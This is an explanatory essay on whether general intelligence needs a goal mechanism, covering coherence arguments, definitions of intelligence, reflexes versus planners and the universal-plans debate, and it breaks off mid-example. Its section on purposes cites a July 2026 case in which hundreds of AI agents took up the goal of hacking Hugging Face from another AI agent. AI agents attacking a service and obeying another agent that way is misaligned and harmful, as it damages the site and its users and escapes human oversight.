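# Can a general intelligence work without a goal mechanism?

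## What counts as a goal mechanism and as general intelligence

A goal mechanism is whatever in a system ranks possible outcomes and uses the ranking to select actions, thoughts or observations. People, animals and most of the programs that engineers call agents seem to have one. Researchers disagree about whether a machine could be generally intelligent without one. Some hope so, because a machine without goals seems safer. Others think it's impossible, because nothing in such a machine would determine what to model, look for, think about or do.

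Two ways of driving to a railway station illustrate the question. In the first, the driver types the destination into a route planner that holds a map. In the version that the University of Oxford's *System and agents* describes for students, every move has a condition and an effect. To move from junction a to junction b, the car must be at a and a street must join a to b; afterwards, the car is at b. The planner searches for a chain of such moves that ends at the station. In the second, the driver follows a written list of fixed turns: left at the church, second right, straight on at the lights.

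The planner and the table normally produce the same route. If a street is closed, the planner removes it from its map and searches again, but the table still directs the car down that street. If the driver wants to go to the hospital instead, the planner only needs the new destination, whereas someone has to rewrite the table.

The planner's map is a world model, stored knowledge that a system can use to predict what follows from a situation or an action. The planner's goal mechanism is the destination together with the search that favors routes ending there. The table is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and a system that consists only of a policy is a fixed-response design. The planner, unlike the table, has flexibility, the ability to act well when the task or the environment changes, without anyone rebuilding or retraining the system. The table is a goal-free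 design, and so is the map by itself, but the planner as a whole is not.

### Four things people call a goal

Nothing in the table refers to the station, yet the car that follows the table gets there every day, and somebody wrote the table for that purpose. Whether the car has a goal depends on what "goal" means, and people use the word for at least four things.

In the loosest sense, a system has a goal if an outside observer finds that describing it as having one fits its behaviour. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* offers a rough test, on which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The route planner passes because it reaches the station from any junction on the map, while the table fails because the same turns from two streets away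 lead somewhere else. Since the test considers only behaviour, a longer table with an entry for every junction in town would also pass, though nothing in it compares one outcome with another. A marble in a bowl would pass too, because it settles at the bottom wherever it is released. Armstrong calls the definition somewhat informal and the general problem very tricky.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that whether a system has a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards it, not on the system alone. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards), adopted this view in a short 2016 text. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises the argument with a thermostat. Someone who lives in the house does best to think of it as trying to hold a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think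 about its mechanism. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, used this idea to define a goal-achieving system as one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) argues that the stance is becoming more useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also gives an example of how such a description can fail. "It tries to keep the room at 20 degrees" is accurate only while the machinery around the thermostat stays the same. If the thermostat is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, every drop in temperature triggers more cooling, and the room keeps getting colder.

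A represented target, by contrast, is something inside the system, like the destination in the planner's memory. Armstrong draws this distinction using utility functions, which assign each outcome a number, higher for better. Programmers may write such a function into a program, which then acts to maximise it, or an outsider may write one down to summarise preferences that the system shows in some other way. If the function is written into the program, replacing it while leaving the planning unchanged makes the system pursue something else. Armstrong notes that neural networks and humans do not have a clear and separate function of this sort. This makes it much harder to find out what targets they represent, if any.

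The target can also be a probability distribution g over observations, which records what the system acts to observe. This is the form it takes in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Levine sets beside the classical picture. For example, a creature whose g puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. A distribution of this kind and a utility function can be translated into each other. If the utility of each observation x is log g(x), choosing actions that lead to probable observations under g is the same as maximising expected utility (the theory adds a separate term for information gained). So a system whose designers describe it as pure prediction may still contain a goal mechanism, if one of its distributions works as a standard that it acts to meet.

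The thermostat is a borderline case. It compares the current temperature with a stored setting, but it doesn't compare what would happen with the heater on to what would happen with it off, which is also why it fails after the rewiring.

People also say "goal" when they mean the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts a system to improve. In reinforcement learning this is reward, a number that measures how good an outcome was. The objective is part of the training procedure, and the trained system need not represent or pursue it. According to Levine, a system that learned from reward often does not go on to seek reward, especially where conditions in use differ from those in training, and a theory that could predict what a system will pursue from its training would be an important advance.

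That leaves the purpose held by whoever uses or judges the system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call the criteria for an agent's success its performance measure, and observe that some agents could not give an opinion of how well they are doing. An old objection is that software can have goals only in this sense. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents, citing July 2026, when hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human.

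A system may need a goal mechanism even when its purpose comes from a person. A reader commented under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* that an intelligent agent's goals need not be its own: "An intelligent servant is quite conceivable." That is true, but a servant who finds the shop shut and works out where else to buy bread is still ranking outcomes, according to someone else's wishes. Similarly, the route planner compares routes by whether they reach the station, even though only the driver cares about getting there. Having no wishes of its own is therefore a much weaker requirement for a machine than having no goal mechanism.

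### Why a description that fits is not enough

Many arguments about advanced AI have relied on the outside description, usually starting from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, they do not jump when probabilities change slightly, and mixing both gambles with the same third one leaves its preference unchanged. Then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. An agent that breaks these rules can be exploited. For example, one with circular preferences will pay to trade its way round the circle and end up poorer. So a very capable agent should look as if it maximises expected utility, which seems to imply that it must have goals.

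Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that the last step fails. Take any policy at all. Write h for the history so far and a for the next action, and define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy maximises U because it earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less. For the table of turns, U awards a point for going left at the church. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with A. Both maximise a utility function, but it is hard to see the twitching robot as having preferences, or to say what exploiting it would mean. The theorem still has content, but it starts from preferences over outcomes. If an "outcome" can be a whole history of the universe, any observed behaviour fits a consistent set of preferences.

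Sutton's criterion is stricter than this because it includes the word "usefully". Shah's U only restates the policy, so it predicts nothing new for someone who already has the policy. Knowing that the planner is going to the station, however, lets us predict what it will do on streets where nobody has seen it drive.

Even when it is useful to describe a system as having a goal, the description doesn't show how the system works inside. Levine points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model and a goal. A driver who turns left may want to reach the station and believe it is to the left, or want to avoid it and believe it is to the right. The dispute over goal-free machines therefore has to be about mechanism, specifically whether anything in the system ranks outcomes and whether the system uses that ranking to choose its actions. Shah would expect an agent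 that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to behave in a goal-driven way most of the time, because a function must be fairly simple to be represented explicitly.

### Definitions of intelligence that contain goals

General intelligence poses a different difficulty because several of the best-known definitions of intelligence already mention goals. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton accepts this definition, and in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* he calls having a goal a central part of the mind.

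The psychologist Steven Pinker proposes defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He argues that any definition must include the goal, because the same basketball strategy is intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for a team that wants to throw the game. A goal in itself is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so something outside the system must build it in, as natural selection did with humans. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that "general intelligence" is a meaningless phrase.

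Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the most exact version. They went through ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, noticed how often these speak of success or profit, and took that to imply an objective. Their informal definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal one is a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for all μ in E

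- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action from the whole history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward from the same history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
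- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a fixed reference computer. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give an agent its goal through a reward, a signal of how good its present situation is, much as a trainer uses treats with a dog. They considered building a goal into each agent, but that would limit the agent to one goal, and explaining a goal in words would require the agent to understand language.

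Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable, but some comparisons are easy. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess superbly, also scores low, because it can do nothing else and chess is a single complex environment with a tiny weight. A very simple learner scores higher than Deep Blue. It records which rewards followed which actions after each observation, then takes the action that looks best nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise.

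If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, general intelligence requires goals by definition. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but they set the case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Shah imagines an agent that can predict the world very accurately and knows how to bring about different outcomes, but whose predictions never affect what it does. He thinks this agent is possible in principle, though he agrees that nobody would ever build one. He also thinks it seems intelligent, and that anyone who denies this is defining intelligence as goal-driven.

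The definitional "no" does not show that an agent needs an internal goal mechanism. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment defines the goal by supplying the reward, and the agent's internal workings are unrestricted. The formula needs a standard of success, like Russell and Norvig's performance measure, but nothing inside the agent that ranks outcomes. We can therefore require success across many environments, judged by an external standard, and leave the mechanism open. General intelligence then means flexibility over a very wide range of tasks. In Legg and Hutter's example, if the rules of chess change, Garry Kasparov is still a formidable player, while Deep Blue is useless until its engineers intervene. Pinker's doubt about all-purpose intelligence does little to undermine this definition, because flexibility comes in degrees. Some definitions leave goals out altogether, such as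 those based on learning efficiency or prediction in Chen's (2026) survey, *On the universal definition of intelligence*.

### Three questions instead of one

With these meanings apart, "can a general intelligence work without a goal mechanism?" turns out to be three questions.

Some components are goal-free, such as a map, which ranks nothing. It is uncertain how much a goal-free component could do. The most ambitious proposal is a predictor, which outputs probabilities or continuations without selecting them for their effects.

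Without a destination, the route planner still has its map, but it has nothing to search for. The destination may come from a person or from a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that controls what a model is asked and how its answers are used. The goal is then outside the planner, so whether the whole flexible system is goal-free depends on whether the person or scaffold counts as part of it.

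Another question is whether either of these can come from a process that has no objective. Whoever wrote the table of turns had the station in mind at every line, even though the station doesn't appear in the table.

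## The argument that intelligence needs goals

The usual argument that general intelligence needs a goal mechanism starts from scarcity. A system with limited time, memory and energy can't take every action, check every fact or follow every line of thought. In steps:

1. A bounded system can do only a few of the things open to it.
2. Something must select which of them it does.
3. An intelligent system selects well, and selecting well requires a standard that makes some selections better than others.
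4. A standard that ranks outcomes, and that the system uses to select, is a goal mechanism.

So a bounded intelligent system has a goal mechanism.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Someone with twenty errands can do them in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, and a computer checking a billion a second would need 77 years to go through them. Premise 2 is a minimal claim, since even a coin toss selects. Premise 4 only applies the definition of a goal mechanism. Most of the disagreement is therefore about premise 3, and about whether the standard it requires is the kind that premise 4 describes.

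### Two published versions

In *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, Kugele and Franklin (2020) argue that a generally intelligent system will probably need three properties. It must be able to think about more than its present inputs, its mental states must refer to things in the world, and it must be autonomous, the property that involves goals. An autonomous agent pursues its own agenda. It prefers some states of its environment to others, can judge its situation by its own preferences, and chooses actions that advance them, though not necessarily the best ones. An agent that acts at random is not autonomous, and neither is an animal whose behaviour a parasite has taken over.

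Their evidence for this requirement is medical. They believe that people and animals with reduced autonomy may suffer from anhedonia (an inability to feel pleasure, or a loss of interest in doing things), attention disorders, or movement disorders such as Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary actions. They conclude that a complete absence of autonomy is "surely inconsistent with general intelligence".

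This inference is weak, because people with these conditions can still have goals. Someone with Tourette's syndrome still wants things, mostly acts on those wants, and would rather not have the tics. Someone who can't concentrate on a task usually still wants to finish it. Anhedonia comes closest to a loss of goals, but a person who has lost interest in most things may still eat, keep appointments and ask for help. The disorders show that people do worse when something interferes with the pursuit of their goals, which is little evidence about a mind that has no goals. Patients who no longer start thoughts on their own are a better test.

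Another gap in the argument is that human brains may need things that other possible minds don't. Reduced blood flow impairs a human brain and a complete loss of it is fatal, but a computer calculates without blood. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) points out that humans are the only example of general intelligence available to study, and proposes a test to avoid defining general intelligence by that one example. A property counts as a requirement only if a system without it would fall short of general intelligence across some non-trivial class of domains. Bakshi's list of 23 requirements includes "intrinsic goal formation", the ability to generate goals instead of receiving them, but Bakshi still regards it and 16 others as candidates. Kugele and Franklin's medical cases don't pass the test because they don't identify a kind of task that a system without an agenda would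 fail.

Even if Kugele and Franklin's conclusion is right, it may not show that general intelligence needs a goal mechanism, because they require so little for an agent to have an agenda. Some reinforcement-learning systems learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each state or action. Kugele and Franklin call this an explicit agenda, since the agent can consult the estimates when choosing what to do. Other systems learn only a policy. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward, and the finished agent carries out actions that have generally proved useful, without estimating the value of anything. Kugele and Franklin say that this agent has an implicit agenda and still class it as autonomous. But it could be a fixed-response design, much like the table of turns, except that training produced the table. General intelligence might then require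 autonomy in their sense without requiring anything that ranks outcomes.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue from definitions instead. Their main aim is to show that an intelligent system doesn't need a body, although its symbols must be connected to something outside themselves. They also argue that it needs motivation, by which they mean whatever sets goals and measures progress towards them. To pursue a goal, a system must be able to rank what it perceives as better or worse for that goal. They hold that a purely predictive model can't do this, because it learns only which symbols tend to occur together.

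Motivation is one of four properties in their account of intelligence, along with prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They collected five established definitions of intelligence and argued that an agent with all four properties would satisfy all of them. This shows at most that the four properties together are enough. It leaves open whether an agent without motivation could also satisfy the definitions.

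Ma and Narayanan also claim that prediction alone would satisfy none of the five definitions. This is easy to accept for Legg and Hutter's definition, which mentions goals, and for the psychologist David Wechsler's, which mentions acting purposefully. It is less obvious for the AI researcher François Chollet's, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns its experience and prior knowledge into new skills. Ma and Narayanan argue that this definition also involves motivation because learning from experience requires some grasp of utility, but anyone who doubts that intelligence needs goals will doubt that premise too.

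They think an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent, even without an agenda of its own, as long as it achieves its goals effectively. They imagine a language model with internet access, files for notes, and a cooperative human who sets its goals and carries out any steps it can't do itself. If told to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline, it might sell code fixes and data processing, compare the average return from each, and do more of whichever pays better. Like the servant looking for bread, this agent has a goal mechanism even though the wish behind it is the human's.

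### Who chooses the problem

In that example the human also chooses the problem. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, think general intelligence begins with that choice. They argue that defining a goal means defining a problem, so an intelligence that works only on goals it already has is not as general as it could be. An earlier kind of intelligence forms or identifies the problems. They compare this to a baby learning to talk, who learns even though nothing it says is clear at first. Goals can also take shape gradually, as an agent interacts with its surroundings and with other agents whose goals are no more settled than its own.

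Weinbaum and Veitas therefore reject premise 3 if it means that the standard must come before the intelligence. They also question premise 1, which assumes an agent with a clear boundary and a given set of things it could do. They regard the process that produces such an agent as itself intelligent.

They also consider whether a "universal goal" could make a goal-driven agent fully general. They call the idea absurd, because any action that served some of the goals inside it would harm others. An agent that wanted a room to be both hotter and colder would have no reason to touch the heating. But a mechanism that serves narrow goals can still be general, because it doesn't have to pursue them all at once. The route planner accepts any destination on its map and plans for one at a time.

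Weinbaum and Veitas accept much of the argument once an agent is operating. They hold that an agent can operate intelligently only from a particular perspective on its environment, and that a goal provides this perspective. They disagree mainly about the earlier stage, when goals form, but their position there has a difficulty. A child who becomes curious about insects seems to have found a better problem than one who spends every day counting the same three pebbles. If "better" refers to something the child already had, such as pleasure in discovering new things, then a goal mechanism existed before the new goal did. If it refers to nothing, it's unclear why forming goals should count as intelligence and not merely as growth. Weinbaum and Veitas admit that open-ended intelligence is a concept that "can never be spoken of clearly".

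### Knowledge that never reaches behaviour

Shah rejects a different part of premise 3, the assumption that an intelligent system must select its actions well. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes an agent whose predictions never affect what it does, so it could spend all its time twitching. One way to defend calling this agent intelligent is to treat intelligence as a capacity, which it can have without using, just as a locksmith on holiday can still open locks.

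One reply to Shah is that limits on computation make goals necessary in practice. Shah gives the example of an agent without goals that follows a policy with a randomly generated action for every possible history. This agent would need to store an action for each history. If it can observe one of two things at each step, there are 2^300 possible histories after 300 steps, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so no physical system could store that many actions. A real agent therefore needs a compact program, and according to this reply, a compact program that acts well in a great many situations must be goal-directed to some degree.

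These numbers rule out the giant table, but not the twitching robot, whose program could be one line long, or an accurate predictor attached to such a robot. The reply also gives no reason to doubt possibility in principle, which is all that Shah claims.

Because of the same limits, the predictor can't work out everything that will happen. To become as knowledgeable as Shah imagines, it has to choose well what to predict. Premises 1 and 2 then apply to the agent's thinking, so it may need a standard for choosing what to think about, even if its behaviour is trivial and needs none.

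The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined whole minds of this kind, called "weather watchers", which think and feel but have no disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports his reasoning that they could be imaginary beings born unable to act, or real people who lost their dispositions to act through neurological injury. Strawson holds that they would still have desires, because some things would please them and others would displease them.

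Strawson argues that weather watchers don't have dispositions to act just because they would reach for things if somebody gave them arms. As Milligan (2007) explains in *Whimsical Desires*, his reason is that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a pile of the chemicals in a human body would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if someone assembled it into an opera lover. Milligan treats a paralysed person differently, as an agent who still has dispositions but can't carry them out. By the same reasoning, a map isn't disposed to go to the station just because an engineer could connect it to a car.

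Whether the weather watchers are a counterexample to the argument depends on what a desire is. According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes would bring it about. The weather watchers would then be thinking creatures without desires. On Strawson's own theory, which ties desire to pleasure, they have many desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a theory by Timothy Schroeder, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A creature that could neither move nor feel could have desires in this sense if it learned in this way.

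A creature may have desires but no goal mechanism, because a goal mechanism has to select something as well as rank outcomes. Milligan describes a man who sincerely hopes that his friend is right about the chemistry of a distant planet. He prefers one outcome to another but can't affect which is true. The pleasure that Strawson's weather watchers take in sunshine is similar if it affects nothing else. If it makes them look for gaps in the clouds or think about tomorrow's weather, they have a goal mechanism that selects observations and thoughts. Strawson's case counts against the idea that a mind must be disposed to act, but it doesn't explain what keeps the weather watchers thinking about the weather.

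### Does reasoning need a desire?

The Humean view, a philosophical theory named after David Hume, is roughly that motivation always requires desire (PhilPapers, *Desire and Motivation*). Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If I believe the shop is open and it is shut, I should change my belief. If I want bread and have none, the desire should lead me to change the world by buying some. Knowing when the shop closes won't get me to go there unless I also want something from it. Pettit (1998) observes in *Desire* that an account of this kind defines desire by the role it plays together with belief, not by any particular feeling. A machine could therefore have desires in this sense without feeling anything. If the Humean view is right, a machine with an excellent world model and nothing else would never do anything on purpose.

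Opponents reply that a judgement about what is good can also move us. Someone who judges that it would be good to attend a parents' meeting may go without any earlier desire to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Lewis's attempt to refute one version of this idea. He showed that equating the strength of a desire with a belief about how good something is leads to contradictions in a standard form of decision theory, because rational agents revise beliefs and desires differently. Other philosophers have tried to save the idea by reformulating it.

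This dispute matters less for goal-free machines than it might seem. If judging one outcome to be better than another can move someone to act, the judgement ranks outcomes and the person uses the ranking to choose. That makes it a goal mechanism, whether or not we call it a desire. A judgement of obligation is a harder case. Someone may keep a promise simply because they made it, without comparing the outcomes of keeping and breaking it.

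The Humean view is also about action, and it doesn't extend easily to reasoning. If I believe that the shop is shut on Sundays and that today is Sunday, I will normally conclude that the shop is shut, however much I want bread. I don't need a desire to do this, and not every inference could need one. If every inference required a desire to make it and a belief that making it would satisfy the desire, then combining the two would be another inference, which would require another desire, and so on forever. So some reasoning must simply follow rules. Pettit calls the states that lead us to reason this way "habits of inference", and asks whether desire is an entirely different kind of state.

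Strawson believes that very little of our thinking consists of actions. Seli (2017) explains in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* that Strawson counts only acts of will and the mental preparation to receive thoughts as actions. He sees decisions, judgements and creative ideas as results that we don't intentionally control. If he is right, the Humean view might apply to sitting down to think about a problem but not to the ideas that then occur to us.

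A reasoner must still select which conclusions to draw. "The shop is shut" implies "the shop is shut or the moon is made of cheese", "the shop is shut or the moon is made of chalk", and so on without end. The rules of logic permit all of these conclusions but give no reason to draw any of them. In people, desire seems to do much of the selecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes T. M. Scanlon's theory that wanting something, in one sense, means that our attention keeps returning to apparent reasons in its favour. It adds that desire directs attention in other ways too, so that someone who wants her football team to win will notice people talking about the match. But this evidence about humans doesn't show that a machine would need desire to select its conclusions.

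### Standards that do not rank outcomes

The argument has a gap between premises 3 and 4. According to premise 3, selecting well requires a standard, but premise 4 applies only to standards that rank outcomes, and some standards do not.

Rules can serve as standards. An inference is valid or invalid under the rules of logic, whatever happens to the person who draws it. The table of turns shows which turn is correct at the church, even though the station isn't listed in it. Someone who follows either can make mistakes and correct them without comparing the consequences.

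Accuracy is also a standard. Ma and Narayanan hold that a purely predictive model treats its symbols as having no relative order, but such a model does order them by how probable they are, and its training favours more accurate probabilities over less accurate ones. Suppose a weather watcher forecasts rain each day with probability p. Its score is (p − x)², where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and a lower score is better. If it rains on a fraction q of days, the average score is:

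(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the error in the forecast, which is zero when p equals q. The second term depends only on how changeable the weather is. If it rains on half of all days, even the best forecast, p = 0.5, has an average score of 0.25. A weather watcher can't affect the weather, so it can only improve its score by improving its forecast. This standard ranks forecasts without favoring rain or sunshine.

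If the creature could make it rain, however, it could also reduce the second term. Making it rain every day would bring q to 1, and the creature could then get a perfect score by always forecasting rain. A creature that chose its actions by this score would be ranking outcomes by how predictable they are, so it would have a goal mechanism. The formula is the same in both cases, but the difference is whether the system uses the score only to correct its forecasts or also to decide what to do.

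A system might therefore be able to learn from its errors without a goal mechanism. But accuracy is a poor guide to what is worth forecasting. A system that chose its questions by how accurately it could answer them would favor things that never change, and would collect many certain but useless facts. It needs some other way to choose what to forecast. A ranking of outcomes could provide one, since a creature that dislikes getting wet has a reason to forecast rain. A simple rule could too, such as always forecasting what the sensors will detect next. To complete the argument, its defenders have to show that no such rule could select well enough over a wide range of tasks.

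## Choosing actions: why fixed responses lose flexibility

Fixed rules can select actions very well as long as the world doesn't change. How well they work after a change depends on the rule and the change, so it helps to start with a very simple machine and alter its surroundings.

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the writer Scott Alexander imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps the camera round and measures how blue the picture is. Wherever the blue passes a set threshold, the robot stops and fires. Its program only maps colours to movements and laser shots, but anyone watching would think the robot was trying to rid the world of blue.

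Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and does the same on every visit. Next he fits the robot's camera with a lens that inverts colours. Yellow things now look blue, so the robot shoots them, and it neither resists the lens nor corrects for it. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Any goal of removing blue would have belonged to the people who ordered the robot.

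He also gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches the module how hologram projectors work. The robot keeps shooting as before because the module isn't connected to the laser. As with Shah's accurate predictor attached to a twitching robot, the machine's knowledge never affects its behaviour, so it adds no flexibility.

In a comment under Alexander's post, Wei Dai describes a robot that behaves the same way but has a goal mechanism. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn some other colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. This robot would also keep firing at the hologram, because its model predicts success every time and nothing corrects the model. So a goal mechanism helps with flexibility only if the predictions it ranks are roughly right, or if the robot revises them when they turn out wrong.

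### Reflexes with memory

Some reflexes cope well with change. The discussion under *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post about reinforcement learning, includes an agent that gets through mazes without a map by using the right-hand rule, which means walking with its right hand on the wall. The agent detects whether there is a wall to its right and a wall ahead, then turns or takes a step. The rule would still work if somebody rebuilt the maze, whereas a fixed list of turns would be useless.

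Wall-following works only when all the walls connect to the outer boundary, though. If the agent starts with its hand on a free-standing block, it will circle the block forever. A little memory fixes this. The agent can record the cell and heading where it began, then cross to a different wall if it returns to that cell with the same heading. Its input now includes a record of the past as well as its present touch.

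The agent still fails when its task changes. If a first-aid kit lies in the middle of a large room, away from every wall, the agent will walk past it no matter how often someone asks for it. It also can't find the shortest way out, because its memory records where it has been but not where an untried turn would lead.

### A table that plays perfectly

A full lookup table is the most ambitious fixed-response design, since it has an entry for every situation. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah compares a lookup table that plays tic-tac-toe with a search program that plays the same game. The program uses minimax, which looks ahead through the possible continuations, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move whose worst result is best. The table lists a move for each board. It needn't be large, because each of the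 nine squares is empty, a cross or a nought, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 boards.

The minimax program and the table play exactly the same moves. Then Shah reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays optimally, but the table loses "against any opponent with half a brain" because it completes the row when given two crosses in a row and an empty third square.

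Ordinary games could never have revealed this difference, so good performance under stable conditions is weak evidence about what is inside a system.

Shah's comparison depends on his minimax program receiving the new rules of the game as an input. If that input weren't updated after the reversal, the program would go on completing rows, just as Wei Dai's robot goes on shooting the hologram. Correcting that one input changes the program's play on every board. The table can't be corrected in one place because the old rules are spread over thousands of entries.

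As with the table of turns, whoever filled in the table did the comparing of outcomes in advance.

### A town with two bridges

We can count the entries that advance work requires for a small town of 100 cells, arranged in ten rows and ten columns. A car can move north, south, east or west, and an impossible move leaves it where it is. A table for one destination needs a move for each cell, or 100 entries, so tables for every destination need 100 × 100 = 10,000. A transition model, which records where each move leads from each cell, needs 100 × 4 = 400 entries, plus a search that strings moves together until they reach the destination.

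A river runs between the fifth and sixth columns, with one bridge in the top row and one in the bottom row. The station is in the bottom right-hand corner. A sensible table sends cars from the western half south to the bottom row, then east over the bridge. Only cars already in the top row use the northern bridge, because that route is just as short for them.

Then the council closes the southern bridge. A planner given this information corrects two transitions in its model, the move east from the cell on one bank and the move west from the cell on the other, then searches again and goes north. In the table, 41 of the 50 entries for the western half are now wrong. These are the entry at the bridge and the 40 entries in the eight rows between the top and the bottom, which still direct cars south into a dead end.

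The full set of 10,000 entries does worse. The closure makes 1,890 of them wrong if each table sends cars to the bridge on the shorter route, or to the northern bridge when the routes are equally long, and has them go north or south before they cross.

Someone could use the corrected model to recompute all the tables, but then the flexibility comes from the model and the search, and the tables only store their results. The tables' one remaining advantage is speed, because looking up an entry takes one step and a search takes many.

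The 10,000 entries may not count as goal-free, because a driver has to enter a destination to use them. The design therefore represents a target, but it doesn't compare outcomes while the car is driving. It can handle a new destination but can't find a way around a closed bridge. A route planner built only to reach the station could find another way there, but the driver couldn't send it anywhere else. A general intelligence needs both kinds of flexibility, to take on new goals and to find new ways of reaching them.

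Even the slot covers only the requests its designer thought of. A driver may want the nearest of several pharmacies, and next week the nearest of several car parks. With 100 cells, there are 2^100 − 1 possible sets of acceptable cells, about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too many to store a table for each. The planner instead searches outwards from the car and stops at the first acceptable cell.

### The dispute over universal plans

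In the 1980s, researchers argued about whether a robot could store a table like this for realistic tasks. The case for trying was that the world is unpredictable. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) pointed out that a robot is not reactive if it follows a plan without checking that its operations have their intended effects. This is a fair complaint against planners, since a route planner that prints a list of turns and never checks the road again is as rigid as the table.

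A classical planner takes one starting state and one final state and produces a sequence of actions to connect them. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) describes a planner that takes only a goal condition. Because this planner can't rely on any particular course of events, it specifies a suitable reaction for each situation it anticipates. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. The program uses a goal to build the plan, but the finished plan only matches situations to reactions. His example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby wanders about and knocks them over. Wherever the blocks end up, the robot finds the situation in its plan and carries on.

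The argument came to a head in four articles in AI Magazine's *Vol. 10 No. 4* (1989). It opened with an attack by Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, who argued that such plans would be far too big. He supposed a robot with n sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and a actions that it can switch on or off, and he counted the possible plans:

number of plans = (2^a)^(2^n)

There are 2^n situations, and for each one a plan selects one of 2^a combinations of actions. Next he counted the electronic circuits that could hold a plan. Each gate in a circuit has two inputs and one output, so there are 16 types of gate. Each of the 2g gate inputs and a action outputs can take its signal from any of the g gates or n sensors. So:

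number of circuits with g gates ≤ 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

Giving every plan its own circuit requires at least as many circuits as plans. With a single action, this takes about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40, so the number of gates nearly doubles with each extra sensor. Approximation doesn't help much in general, because the number of gates grows just as fast even for plans that only determine whether to act, not what to do.

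In one of Ginsberg's examples, a universal plan for stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" has to cover more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. In another, a chess player who sees a winning combination can ignore most of the opponent's bad replies until they happen, but a universal plan must include an answer to every one.

His best example, which doesn't rely on counting, is a baby who keeps moving the first block whenever you go to fetch the second. After a while you stop putting the block back and try something new, perhaps carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom while you work. Whether locking the baby in is acceptable may depend on whose baby it is. Many facts now bear on what to do, and no designer would have connected most of them to stacking blocks.

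*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989), published in the same issue, identified a serious weakness in the counting argument, which is that it concerns arbitrary functions. By the same reasoning, a circuit for vision would have to grow exponentially with the number of pixels, and the work done by business software would grow exponentially with the number of records. Real tasks have structure, so a small program can treat enormous numbers of situations alike. A system can also keep a little memory, whereas Ginsberg's definition allowed only the current sensor readings.

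Chapman backed this up with a program called Blockhead. It copies a stack of lettered blocks, and he ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements. Its central system has 152 gates. Blockhead keeps a few markers on the scene, much as someone might keep a finger on a line of print:

1. It marks the bottom block of the stack that it has to copy.
2. It finds another block with the same letter and marks that one.
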